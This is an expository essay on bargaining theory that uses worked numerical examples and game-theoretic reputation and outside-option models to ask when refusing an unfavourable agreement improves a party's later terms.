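# Whether refusing an unfavourable agreement improves later bargaining position

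## What does a refusal have to achieve to be worth its cost?

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies parties who can gain by cooperating but disagree about how to share the gain. A party that dislikes the terms on offer can accept them or refuse in the hope of getting better ones later. Trade unions, governments in treaty talks, reformers offered half of what they asked for and, more recently, companies that build artificial intelligence all face this choice. People who favour refusal argue that a party which accepts poor terms once will get poor terms again, while those who favour acceptance answer that a party outside the agreement has little say in what comes next. Which side is right depends on a few quantities that a house sale can illustrate.

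### The terms, in one house sale

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house sale. Aruna would sell her house for no less than £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the £20,000 between the two limits is the surplus, which is what they gain together by agreeing. Each party's fallback, which negotiators often call the BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), is what that party gets if there is no agreement. Aruna would keep a house she values at £50,000, and Mohan would keep his money. A party's reservation value is the worst price they would accept if only this deal mattered, which is £50,000 for Aruna and £70,000 for Mohan.

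In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash built the standard theory of bargaining on the fallback. He assigned zero to the outcome in which the two sides do not cooperate and measured each side's gain from there. From a few assumptions about rational and equally skilled bargainers, he showed that they should settle where the product of their gains is largest. If Aruna gains x and Mohan gains 20,000 − x, the product is largest at x = 10,000, which means a price of £60,000. Muthoo expects the same price when the two are equally impatient.

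Offers of £48,000 and £52,000 are therefore unfavourable to Aruna in different senses. The lower offer is worse than her fallback, while the higher one is better than her fallback but well below what she could reasonably hope for.

The meaning of "no agreement" also depends on whether she is pausing or leaving. A fixed offer from another buyer is an outside option, which she can take only by ending the talks with Mohan for good. Her use of the house while the talks continue is what Muthoo calls an inside option. In *BATNAs in Negotiation*, Sebenius (2017) similarly distinguishes between a tactical no to draw out a better offer, a no to "re-set" while the negotiator changes the situation away from the table, and a final no.

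If the parties will bargain again, a refusal can also change the default in the next talks, which is the arrangement in force if those talks fail. Suppose Aruna first lets the house to Mohan for a year, on a lease that renews at the same rent unless they both agree on a new one. The old rent is then the default in next year's talks. Had she turned the lease down, the default would have been an empty house.

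### The refusal condition

If the terms are worse than the fallback, refusal is right even if it brings no later benefit, unless refusing would itself cause a larger harm. Aruna should turn down £48,000 even from a buyer she will never meet again.

Negotiators sometimes sign an agreement even though they have a better alternative. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of research on talks that end without a deal, calls this "agreement bias" and attributes it to valuing agreement for its own sake or failing to take in all the relevant information. The review also notes that a poor agreement can lead to problems that are not apparent at signing, such as an unstable contract, sabotage of its implementation or litigation. A party has to deduct these from the value of an offer before comparing it with its fallback.

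The £52,000 offer is a harder case. Refusing it costs Aruna £2,000 if nothing better turns up, so only a later benefit could justify refusing.

Let a be the value of accepting now and d the fallback. Let V_A be what the party can expect from later rounds if it accepts today, and V_R what it can expect from them if it refuses. Let δ be the weight it puts on the future, between 0 and 1, so that with δ = 0.9 a gain of 10 in the next round counts as 9 today. Accepting is worth a + δV_A in total and refusing is worth d + δV_R. Refusal is the better choice when

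δ(V_R − V_A) > a − d.

The right-hand side is what the negotiator loses now by refusing. The left-hand side is the discounted value of what the refusal gains later. Sebenius gives nearly the same rule, that the least a negotiator should accept is the expected value of the course of action that would follow a "no". The reservation value leaves out the future, so this minimum can be higher than the reservation value, or lower if refusing would do lasting damage.

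Take a case where accepting is worth 10 more than the fallback and δ is 0.9. Refusal has some probability p of winning terms worth 40 more later than the party would have had after accepting. If it fails, the party loses influence worth 15. The expected later difference is 40p − 15(1 − p), or 55p − 15, and the condition becomes

0.9 × (55p − 15) > 10.

Dividing by 0.9 gives 55p − 15 > 11.1, so p must exceed about 0.47. A party should refuse if it thinks its chance of success is 60%, but sign if it thinks the chance is 40%, even though success would bring four times what it gives up today by refusing.

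The threshold for p varies considerably with the inputs. If a failed refusal didn't reduce the party's influence, p would need to be only 28%. If it reduced influence by 40 instead of 15, p would need to be 64%. Impatience has a similar effect, since with a loss of 15 and δ at 0.5, the threshold is again about 64%. The threshold also rises with the quality of the offer. When accepting is worth only 2 more than the fallback, p must exceed 31%, and when it is worth 30 more, p must exceed 88%.

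Negotiators have to guess these numbers, but the condition shows which guesses the decision depends on. People most easily forget V_A. Accepting can raise it if signatories get a seat in the next round, or lower it if a weak deal reduces the pressure for a better one.

### Four things a refusal can change

If V_R and V_A are equal, the left-hand side is zero and refusing terms better than the fallback is a loss. To be worthwhile, a refusal therefore has to change something that matters in a later round, and there are four candidates.

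A refusal can improve a later deal by changing what the other side believes. In Muthoo's example of a wage dispute, the union does not know whether the firm's revenue is high or low. A firm with high revenue would like to claim that it is low, so the claim alone tells the union nothing. But such a firm also has more reason to pay up and avoid a strike. If a firm refuses the union's demand and sits through a long strike, the union can infer that revenue really is low, and it then has reason to settle for less. The refusal is convincing because it is costly, and models of reputation extend this reasoning to many rounds of bargaining and to onlookers. Refusing does not work this way if the other side already knows the facts, and it is wasteful if there is a cheaper way to show them. Muthoo notes that the firm could let the union see its accounts.

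Refusing an agreement gives a party time but does not in itself improve its alternatives, and the time helps only if the party can use it. Sebenius describes a party to a business dispute who stops making cooperative proposals and files suit in a favourable court, which improves its own no-deal position and worsens its opponent's. In another of his examples, a party keeps saying no because delay strengthens its finances while bankrupting the other side.

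A variant of the house sale shows how much a better fallback is worth. Muthoo supposes that on any day there is a tiny chance that the housing market will pick up and end the talks, in which case Aruna would make a profit of £3,000 elsewhere and Mohan £7,000. That leaves £10,000 of the surplus to divide, and an even split gives a price of £58,000. If Aruna's profit elsewhere were £8,000, only £5,000 would be left to divide, and the price would be £60,500. Improving her fallback by £5,000 therefore earns her another £2,500 from the sale. But delay can just as easily hurt the party that refuses. Muthoo's general rule is that the more patient party gets more of the surplus, and the poorer party is usually less patient.

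An agreement signed today can change the default outcome if later talks fail. Nash took this no-cooperation outcome as fixed, and Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes it as the utility of the "status quo". Esteban and Sakovics observe that it is supposed to be the outcome of whatever wasteful interaction follows disagreement, so it depends on what that interaction is. If Aruna lets the house at a low rent on a renewing lease, Mohan can keep that rent next year by refusing any change, and she has to offer him something in return for new terms. Refusing the lease keeps that default from forming. The same reasoning favours accepting a decent lease, because Mohan then cannot easily push her below it.

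The value of a refusal depends partly on whether the others can go on without the refuser. In a two-person sale, a refusal stops the deal. Nash made this assumption by considering only cases in which neither person can affect the other's welfare without consent. With three or more parties, the assumption often fails. Muthoo mentions parliaments where no party has a majority and several must combine to form a government. A small party that turns down the coalition terms may find that the largest party has gone to a rival. Its fallback is then a government formed without it, with a programme it had no part in writing. A replaceable party that overlooks this sets d too high, and probably V_R as well. If the others cannot do without the party, its refusal leaves them with no agreement until they improve the terms.

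### Why stories of successful refusals mislead

The condition above compares the refuser's later terms with the later terms the same party would have had after accepting. Accounts of successful refusals usually compare the later offer with the rejected one instead. Suppose a party turns down an offer worth 10 and later gets one worth 30. Such an account would credit the refusal with a gain of 20. But if accepting the first offer would have led to later terms worth 35, refusing left the party worse off in both rounds.

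Nobody observes that second figure. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference*, a section of a statistics textbook, traces the term to Donald Rubin and Paul Holland. It gives the example of a patient who gets the standard treatment and lives for another four years. Her doctors cannot see that she would have died after one year if she had had the new surgery. Similarly, a government that refused a treaty cannot see what would have happened if it had signed.

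Comparing refusers with accepters can mislead, because the two groups differ before anyone decides. In a hypothetical group of 100 parties, half are strong and end up with terms worth 60, and half are weak and end up with terms worth 30, whatever they do in the first round. If 40 of the strong and 10 of the weak refuse, refusers average 54 and accepters 36. The gap of 18 looks like a benefit of refusing, even though refusal had no effect on anyone's terms.

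Selection can also hide a real effect or reverse it. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) examined a dispute over how often a state's threat to defend an ally stops an attacker. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of those cases as genuine, and at most two as successes. Fearon argues that because states choose which crises to enter, the challengers who defy the most credible threats tend to be those who care enough to risk war. The most credible threats therefore fail most often in the record. Similarly, if parties save their refusals for the hardest counterparts, refusal will look less effective than it is. Statistical controls help only with differences researchers can measure, and *Challenges to Inference in the Study of Crisis Bargaining* calls strategic choices based on partly unobservable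 factors a "grave challenge to causal inference".

Histories favour the walkouts that preceded a triumph or a disaster, and most talks that end without a deal leave no trace in them. Such talks are common. In a survey by Schweinsberg and colleagues, 29% of respondents' most recent negotiations had ended without a deal, as had 55% of 25 million eBay negotiations in a study they cite. Many of these were not deliberate refusals. When Schweinsberg and colleagues asked people about their latest failed negotiation, 39% said that one side had wanted the impasse, 17% said that both had, and 44% said that neither had. A refusal that worked may also have been a bad bet. At p = 0.3, the party in the worked example should have signed, but three in ten such parties would still succeed by refusing.

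Laboratory experiments can avoid the selection problem by assigning people to conditions at random, but many are set up in a way that discourages refusal. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe two studies of American and Taiwanese negotiators. In the first, 29% of the talks ended in impasse. For the second, the researchers added an instruction about reaching agreement and some questions to answer afterwards, and the rate dropped to about 1%. More than half of the 1,015 studies that the reviewers coded had no mention of impasses in their results.

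Historical cases can still be informative if they show more than that better terms followed a refusal. A claim that refusing worked by changing the other side's view of the refuser should come with some sign that this view changed. A claim that it worked by improving the refuser's fallback should come with evidence of an alternative that the refuser did not have before and could not have built after signing.

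## When does a refusal change what the other side believes?

A refusal changes what the other side believes only if a weaker party would have been less likely to refuse. This is why the long strike in Muthoo's wage dispute was informative. If strong and weak parties are equally likely to refuse, a refusal doesn't change the other side's beliefs, even if the party loses a lot by refusing.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change in belief. A refusal multiplies the odds that the refuser is strong by a strong party's chance of refusing divided by a weak party's chance of refusing. If strong parties always refuse and weak ones refuse half the time, a refusal doubles the odds.

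Weak parties can also refuse in order to seem strong. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* that a party may reject an offer it finds acceptable in the hope that the other side will revise its beliefs and offer more. The more convincing a refusal is as a sign of strength, the more weak parties will copy it, which makes it less convincing.

### A refusal in two rounds

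Suppose a buyer and a supplier can earn 100 together. The buyer makes the offers and gets nothing without a deal. The supplier can turn to another customer, but only after the talks have failed for good. That customer would pay a strong supplier 60 and a weak one 20. Only the supplier knows its type, meaning whether it is strong or weak. The buyer believes it is strong with probability 0.2. The buyer first offers 25. If the supplier refuses, the buyer makes one last offer in a second round. As before, δ is 0.9.

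If the buyer's last offer is 60, both weak and strong suppliers accept and the buyer keeps 40. If it is 20, only a weak supplier accepts, so the buyer keeps 80 or gets nothing. If the buyer believes the supplier is strong with probability μ, the low offer has an expected value of 80(1 − μ). The buyer therefore has reason to raise its offer to 60 only if μ is at least 0.5.

In the first round, a strong supplier refuses 25 because its fallback alone is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 today. A weak supplier can count on only 0.9 × 20 = 18 if it refuses, so it loses 7 unless the buyer raises the offer. Because of this difference, a refusal can be evidence that the supplier is strong.

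A weak supplier that always refused would gain nothing by it. The buyer would learn nothing, keep its belief at 0.2 and offer 20. But weak suppliers can't always accept either. A refusal would then prove strength, the buyer would offer 60, and a weak supplier could get 54 in today's terms by refusing. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, weak suppliers refuse some of the time. If they refuse with probability x, the buyer's belief after a refusal is

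0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8x),

which equals 0.5 when x = 0.25. At that belief the buyer is indifferent between its two offers. It has to raise its offer just often enough to leave weak suppliers indifferent as well. If it offers 60 with probability q, this requires

25 = 0.9 × [60q + 20(1 − q)] = 18 + 36q,

so q = 7/36, or about 19%.

The refusal raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that the supplier is strong from 0.2 to 0.5, but the buyer usually keeps the offer low. If the buyer raised the offer more often, every weak supplier would refuse, so a refusal would leave the estimate at 0.2.

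Neither type ends up better off because of the change in belief. A weak supplier expects 25 whether it accepts or refuses. A strong one gets 60 from either the buyer or its other customer, so its fallback justifies refusing. In the 81% of cases where the last offer is 20, the strong supplier leaves and the two sides lose a joint gain of 40. That happens in about 16% of all such negotiations.

The 19% does not depend on the buyer's initial belief that the supplier was strong, as long as that belief was below 0.5. If it was 0.05, weak suppliers would refuse only about one time in nineteen, and a refusal would still raise the belief to 0.5. The 19% does depend on the size of the first offer. If that offer had been 40, a weak supplier would have given up more by refusing and would have needed a 61% chance of a raise to make up for it. If the buyer had started with a belief above 0.5, it would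 have offered 60 in the second round anyway. Both types would then refuse the first offer and get better terms, but their refusal would not change the buyer's belief.

The buyer in this example can improve its offer only once, but refusal is worth more against someone who can keep making better offers. Wolitzky considers a seller who names one price after another to a buyer whose valuation could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Buyers who value the good most accept first, so each refusal lowers the seller's estimate of the buyer's valuation, and the seller then lowers its price. Buyers expect this and hold out. In the simplest equilibrium, the seller opens at about 24 when δ is 0.9, and at about 9 when offers follow each other so quickly that δ is 0.99. A seller who could commit to a single price would charge 50. Economists call this result the Coase conjecture, and it depends on the seller being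 unable to stop making better offers.

### Refusing in front of later counterparts

A party that deals with many counterparts in turn can make up the loss from one refusal over all its later negotiations. Economists first modelled this with an established firm that faces a possible new rival in one market after another. If a rival enters, the firm can share the market and earn nothing extra, or start a price war and lose 1. If the rival stays out, the firm earns more than 1. The rival gains 0.5 from a shared market and loses 0.5 in a price war. The price war corresponds to a refusal because the firm loses now and benefits only if later rivals conclude that it would fight them too.

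Reinhard Selten had shown that if everyone knows these payoffs, the firm will never fight. In the last market it has no later entrants to deter, so it shares. Fighting in the second-last market cannot change that, so it shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. Yet in real life people do seem to fight for a reputation, and Selten called this conflict the chain-store paradox.

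Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a small doubt about the firm is enough to remove the paradox. They suppose that rivals see some chance, 1 in 10 in one of their cases, that the firm is tough, meaning that it benefits from fighting. A rival with n markets left, counting its own, stays out if it thinks this probability is above (1/2)ⁿ. With four markets left the threshold is 0.0625, so the rival stays out, and so does every rival before it. In a row of twenty markets, the first seventeen rivals would never enter. The eighteenth faces a threshold of 0.125 and enters. A firm that dislikes fighting then fights a third of the time, and a fight raises the belief that it is tough to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/3) = 0.25, which is exactly the next rival's threshold. The weak supplier's refusals follow the same logic.

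The doubt can be very small if the series is long. At 1 in 1,000, the firm would still be safe in all but the last nine markets.

Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium also gives some support to the claim that a party which accepts poor terms once will get poor terms again. Once a firm shares one market with an entrant, rivals permanently conclude that it is weak and enter every later market. But this follows from the assumption that a tough firm never shares. If tough parties sometimes accept poor terms for good reasons, one acceptance makes a party seem less likely to be tough but doesn't prove that it is weak.

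Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach similar results with a firm that loses from every price war. Its rivals merely suspect that it may follow a fixed rule of fighting all entrants. Milgrom and Roberts define a reputation as the beliefs others hold about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. A reputation is worth more when the player can use it more often and puts more weight on the future.

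Milgrom and Roberts also find that as the rivals' doubt shrinks towards zero, price wars become extremely rare, but the chance of deterring a rival does not fall to zero. Counting price wars would therefore miss most of the strategy's effect. They suggest this may have happened when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States against Maxwell House. The price wars that followed may have helped keep Folger's out of New York City. The case is consistent with their model, but they do not test other explanations.

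In these models the firm responds to entry and does not haggle over a price. Schmidt (1993), in *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game*, extends the reasoning to a seller whose costs the other side does not know. If the costs could be 20 or 60, a seller whose costs are 20 can credibly refuse any price below 60 until close to the end of the series. The result holds for any discount factor δ above 0.5. Simple arithmetic suggests why 0.5 might be the dividing line. If a seller gives up a gain of 1 today to make the same gain in every later round, the later gains are worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which in a long series comes to δ/(1 − δ). This is more than the 1 given up only if δ is above 0.5.

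### When both sides hold out

So far only one side has had a reputation to build. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two parties who can both pretend to be stubborn, meaning that they always demand the same share and never accept less. Each side thinks the other may really be stubborn.

A flexible party has a reason to copy a stubborn one, because changing its demand shows that it is flexible, and the other side can then wait for it to give in. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain that when offers are frequent, a party that reveals its flexibility gets about what it would get by giving in completely. The two sides therefore end up in a war of attrition, a contest in which each decides only how long to hold out.

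Let α_i and α_j be the shares that the two parties demand, which add up to more than 1, and let r_j measure how impatient party j is. If j gives in now, it gets what i's demand leaves, 1 − α_i. If it waits for a short time dt, it loses interest on that amount, or r_j(1 − α_i)dt. But i may give in first. If i does so at rate λ_i, the probability in that interval is λ_i dt, and j would get α_j instead of 1 − α_i, a gain of α_i + α_j − 1. Party j will hesitate between waiting and giving in only if the expected gain equals the cost:

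λ_i(α_i + α_j − 1) = r_j(1 − α_i),

which gives

λ_i = r_j(1 − α_i)/(α_i + α_j − 1).

Side i gives in at the rate that makes side j indifferent between waiting and giving up, so that rate depends on j's impatience. If the rate were any higher, j would certainly wait, and if it were any lower, j would give up at once.

If two parties each demand 60 of a pie of 100, discount the future at 10% a month and have a 5% chance of being stubborn, then λ is 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2, so each gives in at a rate of 20% a month. As a party holds out, the probability that it is stubborn rises from 5% to 14% after five months, 37% after ten and 100% after fifteen. By then every flexible party has given in, so two parties still holding out will never agree.

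Flexible parties lose a lot from this. Levin (2006) notes in *Bargaining and Reputation*, his lecture notes on the model, that nobody gives in at the start in the symmetric case. A flexible party is no better off waiting than giving in immediately, so it can expect only 40. An even split on the first day would have given each party 50. Most of the difference is lost through delay, since there is only a 0.25% chance that both are stubborn. Proposing the even split would not help either party, because it would reveal that the proposer is flexible and leave it with about 40 anyway.

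Asking for more doesn't help. If one party raises its demand to 70 while the other stays at 60, the greedier party gives in at a rate of only 10% a month against the other's 13%, so its reputation for stubbornness grows more slowly. Both parties have to become certain that the other is stubborn at the same time, because a flexible party that knew it was facing a stubborn one would give in at once. For that to happen, the greedier party has to give in immediately 53% of the time. Its expected payoff stays at 40, and its opponent's rises to about 46. If it had lowered its demand to 50, it could have expected 44.5. Refusing is therefore more effective when a party's own demand is moderate.

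Abreu and Gul find that when the chance of real stubbornness is close to zero and the parties can choose among many demands, the delay disappears and the shares depend only on patience. A party half as impatient as its opponent gets two thirds. Pei (2023) explains in *Reputational Bargaining II* that imitating a stubborn type also stops being useful when both sides have outside options that are better than giving in. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer report in *Bargaining and reputation* that laboratory subjects do copy stubborn types. However, Wolitzky calls the model's predictions of no haggling and sudden surrender "counterfactual", because real negotiators often compromise.

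### When a refusal sends the dispute to court

In some disputes, a refusal sends the case to a court or an arbitrator, whose ruling may reveal that the refuser has a weak case. Lee and Liu (2013), in *Gambling Reputation*, model a firm that faces one claimant after another, each demanding a sum. If the firm pays, the claimant leaves. If it refuses, the case goes to court, where the award depends partly on luck but tends to be lower if the firm has a good case. Only the firm knows whether its case is good. Later claimants see the awards and the settlements, but not the demands the firm refused. The firm's reputation is the probability they assign to its case being good.

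Suppose a court would award 20 on average against a firm with a good case and 100 against a firm with a bad one, and that going to court costs the claimant 16. If the firm's reputation is high, a claimant who asks for 20 gets it from either type of firm. A claimant who insists on a trial expects 20p + 100(1 − p) − 16, where p is the firm's reputation, meaning the probability that it has a good case. This equals 20 when p = 0.8. In Lee and Liu's general formula, this upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the trial cost to the difference between the average awards. Above the threshold, claimants settle for the low sum and nobody learns anything more about the firm.

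Below the threshold, claimants ask for more than a firm with a good case would pay. A firm with a bad case could settle for 84, which leaves the claimant as well off as a trial would. But settling would reveal that its case was bad, and every later claimant would demand 100, so the firm would save 16 only once. If it refuses, it expects to lose 100 in court this time, but a run of lucky verdicts could lift its reputation above 0.8 and reduce all its later payments to 20. A patient firm with a bad case will usually refuse.

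Over a middle range of reputations, firms refuse every demand whether their case is good or bad, so claimants learn only from verdicts, not from refusals. At lower reputations, a firm with a bad case sometimes settles, so refusing raises a firm's reputation a little, and this gain can outweigh the damage from losing in court. As firms become more patient, this lower range shrinks towards nothing, more disputes go to court, and the parties waste more on trials.

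The gamble's chance of success depends on the firm's starting reputation. Suppose 100 very patient firms have a reputation of 0.5, so 50 have good cases and 50 have bad ones. The firms with good cases will all reach 0.8 eventually. That reputation is accurate only if 80% of the firms that reach it have good cases, so 12.5 of the firms with bad cases must reach it too, a success rate of 25%. Lee and Liu derive the same figure for an example with this threshold in which each verdict reveals only a little. The chance is 58% for a firm that starts at 0.7 and 6% for one that starts at 0.2.

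Success also takes time, so discounting reduces these chances to the equivalent of 14%, 46% and 2%, given the example's interest rate and informativeness of verdicts. A party with little reputation therefore gains little from going to court, even though it also has little to lose.

A firm that raises its reputation from 0.3 to 0.7 still faces high demands, because claimants lower them only once its reputation reaches the threshold. Similarly, the buyer in the two-round example does not change its offer until its belief reaches 0.5. Lee and Liu cite Alexander's 1991 study of shareholder lawsuits, which found that the estimated strength of a case made almost no difference to the settlement amount.

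Their motivating example is the pharmaceutical company Merck, which refused to settle product liability claims and contested every case in court. It lost the first in 2005, with a verdict of $253 million, but continued to fight for two years and won most of the cases that followed. It then settled another 27,000 for $4.85 billion, or about $180,000 each, far less than experts had predicted at the outset. The sequence fits the model well, but it is a single gamble that succeeded, and juries could have kept awarding sums like the first. The verdicts showed claimants how strong their cases were, so Merck's refusals would have achieved much less if the courts had not kept ruling in its favour.

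### When observers cannot tell why a party refused

In each of these models, observers know what a refusal could mean and are unsure only whether it is true of this party. Real refusals can have many causes. The refuser may have a good fallback, be patient, be bluffing, object to a single clause, or have leaders who can't agree among themselves. Kreps and Wilson allow for some of this variety, since their rivals may be unsure about the firm's costs or suspect that it enjoys being tough. Those rivals don't need to know which is true, because both would lead the firm to fight again, but a negotiator deciding whether to improve an offer needs to know why the other side refused. More money may win over a party with a good fallback, but it is wasted on one that only wants a clause removed, and a party whose leaders are divided may accept the same terms next month.

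Refusals for unrelated reasons can make the signal too weak to change the buyer's offer. In the example of the buyer and the supplier, suppose that half of all weak suppliers turn down the first offer because of quarrels among their owners, which the buyer cannot see. Even if no weak supplier bluffs, the buyer's belief after a refusal rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. That is below 0.5, so the last offer is always 20 and every strong supplier leaves. A refusal never brings a better offer if more than a quarter of weak suppliers refuse for unrelated reasons. If fewer do, other weak suppliers bluff until the total share refusing reaches a quarter, and the buyer responds as before.

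Uncertainty about how patient a refuser is can also work in its favour. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* concludes that a party whose opponent may be patient or impatient, and may also be stubborn, gets almost exactly what it would get from an opponent it knew to be patient. Pei explains that impatient opponents give in first, so anyone still holding out is probably patient. But the result assumes that stubborn types never change their demands. Wolitzky reports that if stubborn types can announce in advance how their demands will change over time, agreement takes much longer and the uninformed party does better.

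A party may also insist on its demand until some date and then accept anything. Wolitzky notes that if such parties exist and don't announce their plans, the argument for surrendering quickly to a stubborn opponent fails. The other side has a reason to wait, and a long refusal no longer persuades it to give in.

A party can remove some of this doubt by stating what it would accept and keeping to it. In Abreu and Gul's model, a stubborn type is recognisable only by its fixed demand, and a party whose demands keep changing looks flexible however often it refuses. Onlookers also need to know what the party turned down, because the failure of talks alone doesn't show whether the refusal was evidence of strength. In the two-round example, a weak supplier would usually have taken 25, so refusing it is some evidence of strength. Even a strong supplier would have taken 55, which is more than its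 fallback is worth in the first round, so a supplier that refused 55 must have had another reason.

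## When do a poor fallback or willing substitutes make refusal useless?

A refusal can fail even when both sides know each other's circumstances and nobody is bluffing. A party with a poor alternative has no reason to carry out a threat to leave, and the deal may go ahead without a party that others can replace.

### When an alternative improves the terms

Suppose two equally patient parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 100, and each rejected offer delays agreement a little. Without alternatives, they split the money about evenly. If one party has an outside option worth 30, the split stays even. That party might threaten to leave unless it gets more than 50, but the other side can ignore the threat because leaving would make the party 20 worse off. If the option is worth 60, the party would leave rather than accept 50, so the other side has to offer 60 and keeps 40. It has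 no reason to offer more, because the party has no better alternative.

Under what economists call the outside option principle, an outside option changes the division only if it is worth more than the party would get anyway, and the party then gets only the option's value. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) contrasted this principle with the common practice of using the outside option as the disagreement payoff in Nash's solution, which would give the party the option's value plus half of the remaining surplus. The party would then get 65 with an option of 30 and 80 with an option of 60. The outside option principle did well by comparison in their laboratory experiment.

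The principle limits what a party can gain by refusing a deal to look for a better alternative. If refusing lets it raise its outside option from 10 to 40, its share of the 100 does not change. Raising the option from 40 to 60 adds 10 to its share, and raising it from 60 to 70 adds another 10.

In the house sale, by contrast, every £5,000 added to the value of Aruna's alternative earned her £2,500, because a change in the housing market could end her talks with Mohan at any time, whether she wanted it or not. An alternative that chance may force on a party affects the price even if she would never choose it, but one she can get only by choosing it affects the price only if she would choose it.

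The examples so far treat the outside option as a fixed sum, but often it is another negotiation. Abreu and Manea (2026), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers. If one values the good at 100 and the other at 60, the outside option principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at about 60. Abreu and Manea find that when the parties are patient, any price from 50 to 100 is possible in equilibrium, depending on what they expect to happen after a refusal.

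Prices near 50 arise if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after failed talks. The buyer who values the good at 100 then has little to fear from the rival, and the seller who turns down a low offer only ends up bargaining with the same buyer again. Abreu and Manea describe such a seller as "loyal to a fault". Prices well above 60 arise if a refusal by the high-value buyer sends the seller into several rounds of fruitless talks with the rival before she returns. The buyer pays more to avoid the wait. One such round supports a price of about 67, and four rounds support about 83. The seller accepts the delay because returning early would get her a worse price.

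Abreu and Manea recover the principle by excluding two patterns of behaviour. In the first, failed talks with a buyer sharply raise the chance of an eventual sale to that buyer relative to the other. In the second, the seller approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail. Abreu and Manea find both restrictions plausible but leave researchers to judge whether the restrictions fit a given case. A negotiator who always returns to the same counterpart after a breakdown follows the first pattern and probably benefits little from having a rival bidder.

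Other models also produce results that the principle would not predict. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a worker who uses a better outside offer to reopen talks with the current employer. If both parties are patient, the model allows any wage between the outside offer and the entire net surplus. Watson (2020), in *On the outside-option principle with one-sided options*, finds that a party can even end up with significantly less with an outside option than without one, if leaving would waste almost none of the two sides' possible joint gain. Abreu and Manea's seller is safer, since she can expect at least 50 even under the expectations least favourable to her.

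### Why a good alternative spoils a bluff

An outside option too small to change an even split can still matter when one side might be stubborn. In Abreu and Gul's war of attrition, flexible parties who each demanded 60 of 100 could expect only 40. An outside option worth 45 to each party would be better than that, though still worse than the 50 from an even split.

A flexible party that faces a firm demand for 60 can now get 45 by leaving or 40 by giving in, so it leaves. Pei explains that this removes the reward for posing as stubborn, which works only if the other side sometimes gives in. A party that tries it gets its outside option of 45, while one that openly proposes an even split gets 50. Flexible parties therefore settle at once, and only a truly stubborn opponent causes a breakdown. Compte and Jehiel (2002) proved this result in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with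 Obstinate Parties* and found a similar one when the options become available only later or only one side has one.

A party that plans to bluff therefore needs to consider the other side's fallback as well as its own. A demand for 60 may work against an opponent whose fallback is worth 30, since giving in is still better than leaving. The same demand ends the talks if the opponent's fallback is worth 45. Compte and Jehiel considered only stubborn demands that leave the opponent with less than its fallback, so their result does not cover a milder bluff, such as a demand for 54.

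A buyer's outside option can also stop a seller from making the price cuts that the Coase conjecture predicts after each refusal. Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, found that when buyers have an outside option, the seller charges the monopoly price in every period. Suppose some buyers refuse the first price and stay. The seller will never cut the price so far that the remaining buyer with the least to gain from the purchase does better by buying than by leaving. That buyer should therefore have left at the start and saved the time. The same reasoning then applies to the next buyer, until nobody stays to wait for a discount.

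The argument depends on the seller making all the offers. In *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), Fanning lets the buyer reply with a counteroffer and lets either side pose as stubborn. He assumes that many different values and stubborn demands are possible, and that real stubbornness is very rare. The seller can then name a take-it-or-leave-it price, but no higher than the lowest outside option any buyer might have or half the lowest value any buyer might place on the good, whichever is larger. If buyers' values are spread evenly from 2 to 100 and each has an outside option worth 1, that limit is 1, whereas Board and Pycia's seller would charge about 50.

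Being able to make counteroffers therefore protects buyers greatly in this case, but refusing still doesn't lower the price later. In another of Fanning's examples, scaled up here to 100, every buyer values the good at 100, and their outside options are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The seller charges about 50. The half of the buyers whose alternatives are worth more than 50 leave immediately, even though nearly all of them could have gained from buying at some lower price.

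An outside option can also hurt its owner by making the other side's refusals harder to interpret. In Wickelgren's (2009) *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a buyer who places a low value on the good shows this by delaying her response. High-value buyers don't want to wait, so they accept the seller's first offer. But if the seller can get 25 on the spot market, and the delay makes a sale to the slow buyer worth only 20 today, the seller will not wait for her. Low-value buyers can then no longer use a long delay to set themselves apart, and high-value buyers no longer always accept at once. Wickelgren shows that the seller can end up worse off than without a spot market.

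### When the fallback changes between rounds

Whether a party should refuse and come back later depends partly on what happens to its outside option in the meantime. Suppose the option is worth 60 today and the other side offers exactly 60. If the party refuses, talks resume in a year, with a discount factor δ of 0.9. By the outside option principle, the party will then get 50 or the value of its option at that time, whichever is larger.

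If the option has risen to 70, the party gets 70, which is worth 63 today, so refusing has gained it 3. If the option is still worth 60, the party gets 60, worth 54 today, and has lost 6. If the option has fallen to 40, the party gets 50 next year, worth 45 today, and has lost 15. The option has to grow to about 67 to make up for the delay.

If the other side also expects the improvement, the party may not need to refuse. A counterpart that expects to pay 70 next year would keep 30 then, worth 27 today, so it does better to offer 63 now and keep 37. Refusing in order to build an alternative therefore helps most when the other side doubts that the alternative will materialise.

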